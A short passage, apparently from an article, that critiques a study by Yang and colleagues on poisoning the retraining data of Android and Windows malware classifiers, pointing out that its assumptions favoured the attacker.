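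The study is not field evidence, because no antivirus company took part and no criminal carried out the attacks. Some of its assumptions also favoured the attacker. Every file added during retraining was poisoned, whereas a real company would also add many from other sources. Yang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could add any of 16,978 features to the Android apps without breaking them, but they treated only 17 of 2,381 features as safe to change in the Windows programs.
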